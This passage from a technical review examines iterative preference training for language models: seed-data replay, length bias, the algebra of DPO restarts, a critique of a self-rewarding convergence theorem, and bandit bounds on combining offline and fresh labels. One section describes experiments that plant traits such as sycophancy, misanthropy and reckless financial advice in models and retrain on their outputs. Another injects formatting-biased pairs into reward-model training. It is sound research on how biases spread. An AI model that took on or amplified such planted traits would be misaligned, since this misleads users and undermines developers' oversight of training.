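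A third round reversed most of this gain. Zephyr fell to 14.02% and Llama-3 to 20.61%. The raw win rates fell too, so longer answers cannot fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

### When replay helps and when it restores the seed's errors

The next table gives the best length-controlled win rate from two rounds for each share of replayed seed pairs.

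| Share of seed pairs | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 18.88% | not tested | 17.87% | 20.71% | 16.90% | 13.40% |
| Llama-3 | 26.93% | 27.55% | 24.78% | 23.59% | 22.57% | 22.50% |

Replay matters less than the penalty. For Llama-3, a tenth of seed pairs added 0.6 points, and larger shares did harm. Zephyr did best with half, but did worse with a quarter than with none. This odd pattern suggests that differences of a point or two may be chance. To explain the results, Chen and colleagues argue that a stronger model writes better pairs and so needs old ones less.

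Zephyr benefited from replay only in the second round. In the first, with the penalty on, replay added just 0.15 points. DICE's scoring method may explain the delay. In the second round, its implicit reward compares the policy after round one with the policy before it, so it reflects only what the policy learned in round one. The second-round labeller had therefore learned only from self-labelled pairs unless replay was used, in which case it had also learned directly from seed labels.

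Reusing the seed pairs alone did not work as well as training on new responses. When Chen and colleagues continued DPO on the seed pairs, Zephyr's score rose to 13.40% and then fell to 4.96%. They attribute the drop to stale data and overfitting.

They did not test replay with a noisy seed, but the likely effect depends on whether the labeller is more accurate than the labels it learned from. A labeller trained on thousands of pairs can be more accurate because training averages out many random flips. Suppose that 30% of seed labels are wrong, but a policy trained on them mislabels only 20% of new pairs. An equal mixture of seed and new pairs then has 25% wrong labels, so replay brings back errors that training had averaged out. DPO can also memorise particular wrong labels, and replaying them makes this more likely. If the seed is so noisy that the labeller has learned some traits backwards,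 replay may instead dilute the labeller's mistakes, although labels that are barely better than coin flips provide little information.

When the seed data has a consistent bias, replaying it pulls the training data back towards the seed's level of that bias. This is useful when the loop has exaggerated a mild preference, as with length in UltraFeedback. But if the seed strongly favours long answers, replay reinforces that preference in every round, because DICE's length penalty balances only the new pairs.

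Kim, Yoon and colleagues tried a more direct way to keep the seed's preferences constant. They had GPT-4o infer which qualities, such as style, tone and harmlessness, had decided each of 10,000 seed labels. They then assigned qualities to new prompts in the same overall proportions and used system prompts to tell the policy which ones to aim for. Over four rounds of SPA or iterative DPO with PairRM, the mix of qualities drifted away from that of the seed-trained model, but with the new method it barely changed. The new method's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 2,412 for SPA, even though it did not penalise length. Its length-controlled win rate was 15.24%, compared with 14.23% for SPA. Because the method reproduces the seed's mix of qualities, it keeps any bias the seed had, though it stops that bias from growing.

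### Comparing DICE's labeller with explicit reward models

Chen and colleagues also compared their labeller, the implicit reward, with an explicit reward model trained from the same SFT model on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. A public reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time.

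This result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that iterative DPO did better with labels from an explicit reward model, but the test favoured the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, where the length-adjusted implicit reward had already picked the best and worst of 16 responses. A labeller is usually more accurate on pairs it scores far apart, and the pairs weren't selected using the other two models' scores. Random pairs of responses would have made a fairer test.

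### Planting a trait and retraining on the outputs

Length is a bias that developers happened to notice. To see what becomes of a known trait, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted one on purpose and trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used seven traits:

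- **bliss**, a mystical and effusive tone
- **lucky**, a superstitious optimism
- **hopelessness**
- **sycophancy**
- **misanthropy**
- **misalignment**, planted with examples of reckless financial advice
- **NVIDIA bear**, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares

For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, its trait score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's.

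In the supervised experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on a small set of seed examples, often only 14 to 26. In each cycle that followed, the latest model answered new prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. Most traits faded or held steady. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

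Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes in setup. The lucky trait grew from 24 seed examples when each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues reran configurations that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that kept the original seed model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it. The second figure is low partly because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait properly. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated, and some models with the lucky trait ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

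Training on free-form documents instead of answers gave similar results. Across four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs.

### What restarting from the initial model changes

DPO was the exception. To plant a trait in Qwen3-4B, the researchers used 100 pairs, each with an example of the trait as the preferred response and the initial model's answer as the dispreferred one. In later cycles, the preferred response came from the latest model and the dispreferred one from the initial model. These responses were labeled only by which model had written them, without anyone judging them, as if users always preferred the newest version.

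When each cycle continued from the previous model, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Sentences became much shorter, but coherence scores mostly stayed high, so a developer could miss the change more easily than in the supervised runs. The traits also grew when the dispreferred responses came from the model two cycles back.

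The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The restart changes both the starting weights and the reference policy in the DPO loss, but it keeps the latest model's responses as the preferred ones. Only those responses carry what the model learned in one cycle into the next.

The algebra of DPO helps explain why this works, and when it might not. The best possible way to tell the two models' responses apart is by the log-ratio of their probabilities. Training to the optimum on such pairs would therefore give

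$$\pi_j \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_{\text{initial}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Under a restart, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial model, and full optimisation would multiply the log-ratio between the latest and initial models by $1/\beta$ each cycle. Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4, so this factor would be at least 2.5. The protection from restarting must therefore come from the small amount of training in each cycle, which was one pass over 40 to 160 pairs. Continuing from the previous model accumulates these short updates, while a restart keeps only the latest. Consistent with this, the only restarted setting that showed growth used a constant learning rate and a larger set of pairs, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

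The restart was also tested on an easy case. After the planting step, the DPO models' trait scores were still close to the initial model's, so these runs show that a faint trait fails to build up, not that a strong one disappears. A restart also discards useful learning along with the bias. Roe and colleagues measured coherence but not whether the models became more helpful, so it is unknown how much useful learning is lost.

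The traits grew reliably when training continued from the previous model and the preference labels always favoured the newer model's responses over the initial model's. Continuing from the previous model was not enough on its own. It made little difference in supervised training on hopelessness and produced no significant amplification in training on documents. DICE and SPA also continue from the latest policy, but their labellers score responses instead of always choosing the newer model's.

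### How well a planted trait stands in for an annotator's bias

The supervised experiments represent biased labelling poorly because they have no labeller. In them, each model learns to copy the previous model's output, and copying loses detail. By contrast, a labeller that prefers long answers picks the longest of several, so the policy trains on answers longer than its own average.

The DPO experiments come closer, but they apply unusually steady pressure toward the trait. Real raters might like some optimism and still reject an answer that contains little else. Their bias would also be one of many influences on each label, whereas every planted example openly showed the trait. However, the loop rewarded any difference between the new model and the initial one, not the trait in particular, so a labeller that specifically favoured the trait might have amplified it faster.

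Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran a test much closer to a real annotator's bias. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response always labeled as preferred. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs were probably enough because the responses differed in no other way and the labels were all consistent, but ordinary annotators would provide a weaker signal.

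They then used a reward model with both biases to train policies on 60,000 prompts, either all at once or in three rounds of 20,000. After one round, the iterative policy was about as biased as the one trained on all 60,000, and by the end it was considerably more biased. Each round started from the previous round's policy and updated the reference policy, as in the DPO runs where planted traits grew.

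They did not try restarting from the original policy each round. Restarting would probably limit the damage from a biased reward model but not remove it, because the reward model would still favour bold text and lists in every round. In the reassurance example, restarting holds the share at 77%, well above the 50% that unbiased labels would give.

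## A theorem on whether repeated rounds erase the starting point

The experiments so far each cover a few models and settings, while a theorem could settle more generally whether repeated rounds erase the influence of the starting point. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the initial model's influence on self-rewarding training decays exponentially with the number of rounds. If this held for the influence of the seed data, developers could worry much less about its faults. But the theorem is about how confident a model is in its own top answer, not whether people would prefer that answer, and even the result about confidence depends on a constant that is itself affected by the initial model.

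### What the theorem covers

In Yuan and colleagues' version of self-rewarding, the model grades responses as a judge. Fu and colleagues study a simpler reward, the log-probability that the current policy gives to a response:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Seed data can affect this process only through the initial policy, $\pi_0$. In each round, the policy writes $n$ pairs of responses, and a DPO-style loss fits the next policy to the differences in reward, with the current policy as the reference. Putting this reward into the exact solution behind DPO gives the best possible next policy:

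$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\,e^{\log\pi_t/\beta}=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Raising probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) named this process sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and analysed a single round of it. Fu and colleagues extend the analysis to many rounds.

They describe the starting model by its condition number, the average inverse probability of its own most likely response:

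$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right],\qquad y_0^*(x)=\arg\max_y \pi_0(y\mid x).$$

If a model gives its top response to every prompt a probability of 1, $\kappa_0=1$. If that probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, $\kappa_0$ is 51, the average of $1/0.5=2$ and $1/0.01=100$, and most of it comes from the uncertain prompts. $\kappa_0$ can be very large for long responses, because a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000.

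The first result is a lower bound for one round. For some hard problem, any method that uses $n$ samples must fail on a share of prompts of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the method can choose from and failure means giving the top response a probability of one half or less. The threshold matters because greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at every step, always finds a response with more than half the probability but can miss one with less. To build the hard problem, Fu and colleagues use mostly prompts that teach the learner nothing. Each remaining prompt has many almost equally likely responses, with one about twice as likely as any other. A learner that sees only a few samples per prompt cannot tell which one it is.

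The theorem's wording doesn't quite match this proof. The wording defines failure as the new model lacking confidence in its *own* top response, while the proof concerns the new model's confidence in the *initial* model's top response. By the theorem's definition, a model that answered "yes" to everything with certainty would never fail.

For $T$ rounds, with $\beta$ at most about $1/\sqrt n$, the second result is an upper bound. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

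$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad\text{with}\quad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\quad B_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{s^{\,T-1}}},\quad s=1+\sqrt{nc},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives to its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its runner-up. The term $B_T$ contains the initial condition number and shrinks exponentially with $T$, while $A$ stays. This is the basis for the claim that the starting point fades.

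The proof has two main steps. First, the fitting error in a round grows with the square root of the previous condition number, because a diffuse policy rarely samples its top response and so provides little data about it. Second, if the new policy is confident on most prompts, its own condition number must be small. Together they give a recursion of the form

$$\kappa_t\le M+K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}.$$

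The square root makes bounds with different starting points converge. With $M=2$ and $K=1$, a bound that starts at 10,000 falls toward 4, reaching 102, 12.1, 5.5 and 4.3 in four rounds. One that starts at 100 also falls toward 4, reaching 12, 5.5, 4.3 and 4.1.

### Where the starting point remains

Those numbers illustrate the recursion, but they can't occur under the theorem's definitions. In the proof, $M$ equals $1+1/c$, so $M=2$ requires $c=1$. The model would then have to be certain of its top response in every round, including the first, and its condition number would start at 1.

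The difficulty is general. Fu and colleagues define $c$ as a minimum over rounds 0 to $T$, and their revised version of February 2026 keeps round zero in the definition. The initial model therefore gives its top response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. Each inverse probability is at most $1/c$, and so is their average:

$$\kappa_0\le\frac1c,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad B_T\le\sqrt{\kappa_0}\le A.$$

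The decaying term never exceeds the permanent one, so extra rounds can at most halve $A+B_T$. That reduction means little in a bound that already omits constant and logarithmic factors.

Consider a model that initially gives its top response a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt and never becomes less confident. Its $\kappa_0$ and $1/c$ are both 10,000. With a million pairs per round, $A+B_T$ is 200 after one round, 109 after three and 101 after five. $A$ accounts for 100 of this in every round, which in this case is exactly $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$. The sum therefore still depends on the model's initial uncertainty through $A$, even though the formula for $A$ doesn't contain $\kappa_0$.

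According to a corollary, the initial influence becomes negligible after roughly $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$ rounds. Since $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, this number is zero or negative, so by this formula the influence is already negligible before training begins. Fu and colleagues also argue that their upper bound matches the lower bound for one round when $\kappa_0$ is large enough for its term to dominate, but $\kappa_0$ cannot be that large.

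Leaving round zero out of the definition would allow a large $\kappa_0$ alongside a large $c$, but would not fix the claim. The assumption would then be that from the first round on, the policy gives its top response a probability of at least $c$. That alone implies $\kappa_1\le 1/c$, so the initial condition number would stop mattering after one round by assumption, and the recursion would add nothing. A useful theorem would have to derive the minimum confidence of later rounds from the initial model and the amount of data.

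### Why confidence is not correctness

Even a repaired bound would concern confidence alone. Suppose that noisy seed data has left a policy with two possible answers to a prompt, and that it gives the worse one a probability of 0.70. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them:

$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2+0.30^2}\approx 0.845.$$

The next two rounds raise the probability of the worse answer to 0.967 and then 0.999. The table compares this policy with a second one that spreads its probability over ten answers but ranks the best one first, giving it 0.19 and each of the others 0.09.

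| Round | First policy: worse answer | Condition number | Second policy: best answer | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 1.18 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

Both condition numbers fall to 1, so both runs succeed by the theorem's measure. But the first policy's chance of giving the better answer drops from 30% to 0.1%, while the second policy's chance of giving the best one rises from 19% to 98%. The first policy had the better initial condition number. Each policy stabilises on whatever it preferred at the start, and swapping the labels "better" and "worse" would change none of the quantities in the bound.

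The proof depends on this. In each round, it bounds the chance that the new policy gives too little probability to the previous policy's top response. When a round succeeds, that response has more than half the probability, so it remains the top response. The more reliably the rounds succeed, the more the initial policy's ranking determines the final answers. The required $\beta$ makes sharpening even faster. With 10,000 pairs per round, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and the exponent is 101, so a single exact round would turn a 70–30 preference into near certainty.

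The theory does explain the second policy. A diffuse model can give a good answer more probability than any other and still rarely produce it, and sharpening makes it produce that answer more often. Huang, Block and colleagues note that self-training cannot create information, but that finding a model's most likely response can be computationally hard even when scoring a given response is easy. Training on high-scoring samples does this search in advance. They acknowledge that this approach assumes the most likely response is useful, and they offer evidence for that assumption. On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have noticeably higher likelihood than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding.

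He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that whether the assumption holds varies from prompt to prompt. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of a final answer. Unsupervised RLVR replaces the check with a signal such as the model's own confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it started with, right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

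He et al. also prove a sharpening theorem for majority voting, in which the model samples many answers and is rewarded for the most common one. If the most common answer never changes and each update raises its probability, the policy converges geometrically to the initial majority answer. Unlike Fu et al., they state explicitly that this amplifies errors when the initial majority is wrong. Training on about 17,000 problems supported this. Majority voting at first matched training on the true answers, but accuracy then fell while the model's agreement with itself kept rising. Tuning only delayed the decline, which came after about 1,000 steps with their most stable settings.

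One of their experiments complicates the two-answer example, which treats each prompt in isolation. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained a separate model on each. On two unseen problems, the models went from wrong to right, even as they became more confident in their wrong answers to the training problem. Training on one prompt affects a model's answers to others, so a wrong initial ranking on some prompts need not lead to wrong answers on the rest. However, the model's reward already tended to favour correct answers on the two test problems.

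The theorem's reward also has no reference model, unlike the implicit rewards in SPA and DICE. It is the raw likelihood of the answer, which was the weakest of the four labellers in Kim and colleagues' second-round comparison. This reward favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by another probability below one. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on it drifted towards answers that were too short.

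### What a theorem about wrong seed labels would need

A theorem that covers wrong seed labels would need a true reward, separate from the model's own probabilities, to define which answers are wrong. It would also need an error rate for the labeller trained on the seed data, and a rule for how that error changes when the labeller trains on its own labels. Pace and colleagues' guarantee for extreme pairs includes a true preference and a bound on the teacher's error, but it covers only one round of labelling.

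*Rate or Fate?* (2026) supplies a true reward and an error rate for a whole training run. It models a checker that passes a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of incorrect ones. Write $J$ for the first share minus the second, and $p$ for the policy's probability of answering incorrectly. Then $p$ changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-J\cdot\frac{\eta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{\sigma(p)},$$

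where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If the checker passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones, errors die out from any starting point between 0 and 1, and noise only slows this down. If it passes incorrect answers more often, they take over.

A checker that reverses each verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$ has $J=1-2\varepsilon$. Flipped labels shrink a preference margin by the same factor. At $\varepsilon=0.45$, $J$ is still 0.1, so the policy should improve slowly. Zhang and colleagues' policy collapsed at that flip rate, but their labeller was a reward model. It may have turned random flips into consistent mistakes, which would make $J$ negative on some prompts. In the two-answer example, the policy rewards the worse answer and not the better one,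 so $J$ is effectively −1.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives some support to the prediction for positive $J$, based on a preregistered experiment with real software tests that wrongly passed some faulty programs. During training, the share of these errors fell in one of the three families of runs, as predicted, but stayed flat in the other two. Wrongly rewarded bugs were also concentrated in particular tasks, though the averages don't show this. These results may not carry over to a self-labelling model, which learns from the policy's output, unlike the checkers in the experiment and the mathematical model, so its $J$ can change from round to round.

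Whether the starting point's effect fades depends on how the labeller's error changes from round to round. Suppose each round halves the error and then adds two percentage points. Labellers that start with errors of 20% and 40% reach 4.5% and 5.1% after five rounds, and both approach 4%, so the effect fades. If each labeller instead reproduces its predecessor's mistakes exactly, the errors stay at 20% and 40%.

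*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that error shrinks geometrically towards a floor when two classifiers label examples for each other, each using a different view of the same data, such as an image and its caption. The error shrinks faster the more independent the two views are. But a language model that labels its own responses has no second view, and its labels tend to repeat its own mistakes.

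Measurements from language models point to a less favourable rule. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority-vote labels improved at first, but its labels kept getting less accurate until performance collapsed. Masking the wrong labels kept training stable, which suggests that they caused the collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), labels computed once from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave similar performance to labels that changed with the policy, and training was much steadier. Zhu and colleagues' frozen judge had a similar effect on preference training. Freezing the labeller prevents its error from either growing or shrinking.

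Theorems that guarantee better answers over many rounds usually rely on an outside judgement. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) proves that even a model that starts out wrong on every prompt converges to an optimal one. A filter keeps only correct responses, and a weak outside labeller, who is right only some of the time, handles the prompts on which the model still fails. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* gives guarantees for expected reward, also with an outside check on the model's outputs. As the model improves, more of its responses pass this check and the next round has more data, until the gains level off.

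Two other models of self-improvement leave the question of wrong labels open. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) represents human values as directions in a language model's internal representations. A language model improves by judging its own responses only if the direction it uses for judging tracks those values better than the direction that produces its ordinary responses. Bad seed data could presumably violate this condition, but the paper doesn't describe how the judging direction would change over later rounds. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun et al., 2026) models the whole course of training using the gap between a language model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions. Sun et al. find that a limited amount of external data has about the same effect on final performance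 no matter when in training it is added.

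## Combining a noisy starting dataset with fresh feedback

How quickly fresh labels correct a faulty seed dataset depends partly on how much weight the learner initially gave that dataset. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a setting simple enough to calculate how much weight the dataset should get.

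### Learning from a rater of uncertain competence

In a bandit problem, a learner tries options from a fixed set, called arms, one at a time to find out which has the highest average reward. In a linear bandit, each arm $a$ is a list of $d$ known features, and its average reward is the weighted sum $\langle a,\theta\rangle$, where the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Here the arms represent possible responses, and $\theta$ represents what a user values. The learner starts with a rater's earlier comparisons between arms, then collects numerical scores from the user.

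The method, warmPref-PS, uses posterior sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$. At each step it draws a $\theta$ from this distribution, picks the arm that would be best if that $\theta$ were correct, observes a score and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The learner tries several arms while it is uncertain, because the draws differ, then settles on one as scores accumulate and the draws converge.

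The rater's comparisons enter through the prior, the distribution that the learner holds before the first score. The model assumes that the rater has weights of their own, $\vartheta$, and prefers arm $a_1$ to arm $a_0$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(b\,\langle a_1-a_0,\vartheta\rangle\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta,\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}I\right).$$

Two numbers describe the rater's competence. Deliberateness, $b$, measures how carefully the rater applies their own weights. At $b=0$ the rater picks at random, and at very large $b$ the rater always picks the arm they value more. Knowledgeability, $\lambda$, measures how close those weights are to the user's. The new prior is the original prior multiplied by the probability of every recorded label.

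A learner that overestimates $b$ gives the labels too much weight. Suppose it is told that two arms differ in reward by 0.2 but not which is better, and the rater prefers the same arm three times. The probability that this arm is better is 99.8% if $b=10$, but only 65% if $b=1$.

Knowledgeability, $\lambda$, limits how much the learner can infer from the labels, however many there are. More labels from one rater average out careless errors and give a more exact estimate of $\vartheta$, but each weight in $\vartheta$ still typically differs from the user's by about $1/\lambda$. If the user's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the comparisons provide at most as much information about a feature as $\lambda^2$ scores would, which is nine scores for $\lambda=3$ and 10,000 for $\lambda=100$. With a suitably low $\lambda$, a few dozen scores can outweigh a large but mistaken seed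 dataset. Roughly, $b$ accounts for random errors in the seed data and $\lambda$ for consistent bias.

### What five comparisons saved

Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version on synthetic problems with ten arms, four features and 100 steps, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. With five comparisons from a "mediocre" rater ($b=5$), regret was 25–50% lower than with the baselines. It fell further with more comparisons and with more careful or knowledgeable raters.

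The mediocre rater was careless but had little bias, because the default $\lambda$ was 100. By the calculation above, that rater's labels could deserve as much weight as 10,000 scores, and the test ran for only 100. The main result therefore shows that a few noisy comparisons save effort, but not that fresh scores can correct for a badly biased starting dataset.

The researchers also tested the algorithm with wrong values for $b$ or $\lambda$, and separately with $b$ estimated from the comparisons. Regret rose but stayed below that of the baselines. Estimating $\lambda$ would be harder, because a rater with consistently mistaken values produces labels as consistent as an accurate rater's, and the two can be distinguished only with fresh evidence.

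The paper also gives a regret bound that stops growing with time if there are many comparisons and the rater is nearly perfect. The proof relies on the claim that few arms have either won a comparison or never appeared in one. But with a perfect rater and plenty of data, every arm except the worst will have won a comparison, so nine of the ten arms meet this condition. The bound is plausible, since such a rater would reveal the best arm, but this argument does not prove it.

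Unlike this bandit, a language model has no short list of responses to try in turn, and it can be judged only on the responses it writes. It also isn't given the features that determine reward, and its developers usually collect preferences, not scores. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a reward model could supply the scores, and note that such models typically learn from the offline preferences. The scores would then not be fresh evidence, and the rounds would be self-labelled. In their experiments, the scores came from the true $\theta$.

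### How many fresh samples a seed is worth

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, derive an exchange rate between old and new data. Their result is for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards directly. With $N_0$ offline samples and $N_1$ online ones, the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

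$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C+N_1}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Without the offline data, the bound would be $1/\sqrt{N_1}$. Each offline sample therefore counts for $1/C$ of an online one. The researchers also construct a problem on which no algorithm can do substantially better.

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how well the old data represents the best policy. Let $U(\pi)$ be the typical error in estimating a policy's value from the old data, $\rho$ the policy that generated this data, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Then

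$$C=\left(\frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\rho)}\right)^2.$$

If the best policy generated the data, $C=1$. If the best policy's value is about 4.5 times harder to estimate than $\rho$'s, $C$ is about $4.5^2$, or 20, because making an estimate 4.5 times more precise takes about 20 times as many samples.

A seed of 2,000 samples with $C=20$ is thus equivalent to about 100 fresh samples. The table shows how much a seed of this size lowers the bound.

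| Fresh samples | $C=1$ | $C=20$ | $C=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 29% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

After 10,000 fresh samples, the seed with $C=20$ hardly matters, and even one from the best policy helps only a little.

This exchange rate accounts for poor coverage but not for bad labels. If random flips had reversed 30% of the seed labels, a learner that knew the flip rate could expect the labels' information to shrink by a further factor of $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 0.16$, as derived earlier. The 2,000 labels would then carry as much information as 320 clean ones, worth about 16 fresh samples at $C=20$.

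A consistent bias can do lasting harm if developers pool old and new labels without weighting them. Suppose people are evenly split between two styles of answer, but the seed labels favour one style 55% of the time. Pooling 2,000 seed labels with 10,000 fresh ones gives an expected preference of 50.8% for that style. The fresh labels alone would give a better estimate, with no bias and a sampling error of only 0.5 points. Weighting the seed labels by how knowledgeable the rater is would avoid most of this harm.

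The most useful seed also depends on whether the developer cares about regret, the reward lost during training. The relevant coefficient for regret depends on how well the seed covers *suboptimal* policies. A dataset generated entirely by the best policy contains little evidence that the alternatives are worse, so the learner still has to try them. In one of Huang, Li and colleagues' simulations, such a dataset led to slightly higher regret than having no offline data. A developer who wants only a good final model should favour a seed rich in excellent responses, while one who trains on live users also needs examples of what to avoid.

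### What changes when the feedback is a preference

A comparison provides information only about the qualities on which two responses differ. If every pair in the starting dataset contains two equally accurate answers of different lengths, the labels can't show how much accuracy matters, however good the answers are. Coverage of preference data therefore has to be defined by the differences between responses.

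Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prove results for this kind of feedback under the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards that are linear in $d$ features. Each round, one response comes from the current best policy. If the seed adequately covers the differences between the best policy and a reference policy, the second response can come from the reference policy. If not, it comes from a policy chosen to differ from the first where the reward is most uncertain. With this exploration, the guarantee holds even with a poor seed. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ fresh labels, multiplied by a constant that grows quickly with the range of rewards.

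Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, set out to show how much a seed reduces this cost. Their algorithm, HPO, trains on a mixture of seed pairs and fresh pairs, with a bonus for exploration. They prove that learning from $n$ pairs of only one kind has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$. For the mixture with $T$ fresh pairs, they give an upper bound of order

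$$\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of feature directions that the seed covers poorly. With 100 features and 25 poorly covered directions, this would halve the error. An attraction of the idea is that the seed need not contain anything close to the best policy's responses, because poor responses can also show what a feature is worth.

However, the formula overstates how much the seed helps. If the seed covers every direction, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is zero, and so is the predicted error, even though the labels are noisy and finite in number. This happens because the proof drops the well-covered directions from a sum to which they still contribute. With the missing terms restored, a seed that covers 100 features evenly lowers the bound by only about 7% after 10,000 rounds, if the algorithm uses as many seed pairs as fresh ones and implicit rewards are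 at most 1 in absolute value. A large seed may well help more than this, but the proof doesn't show it.

Results were more encouraging in a small simulation with 500 possible responses, 100 features and 500 seed pairs from the reference policy. Methods trained only on the seed pairs did poorly. HPO, which combined them with fresh pairs, outperformed purely online methods that used the same total number of pairs. The seed labels followed the same true reward as the fresh ones, so this experiment also tests the seed data's coverage, not the effect of biased labels.

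### Fresh labels on a real language model

Xiong and colleagues also compared old and new labels on a language model with three billion parameters. A larger reward model, treated as ground truth, supplied all the labels and scored the final policies. Each method applied after supervised fine-tuning had a budget of about 77,000 labelled pairs.

| Training | Where the labels went | True reward |
|---|---|---|
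| SFT model | No preference labels | 0.27 |
| Offline DPO | 77,000 seed pairs | 2.15 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 77,000 seed pairs to train a reward model, then self-labelled steps | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO with fresh labels | 25,000 seed pairs, then 52,000 fresh pairs over three rounds | 2.67 |

Holding back two-thirds of the labels for later rounds clearly beat using them all at the start, but most of that advantage did not require new judgements. The self-labelled method scored within 0.08 of the freshly labelled one, and on prompts from a different dataset the scores were even closer, at 2.41 and 2.46. When the seed labels are accurate and plentiful, a reward model trained on them can apparently replace the original labeller for a few rounds.

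A noisy seed would probably widen the difference. Zhang and colleagues' self-labelled policy collapsed when its reward model learned from nearly random labels. New labels from an accurate source would at least contradict such a reward model's predictions. None of these experiments combined a deliberately corrupted seed with clean fresh labels for a language model, so none measured the correction directly.

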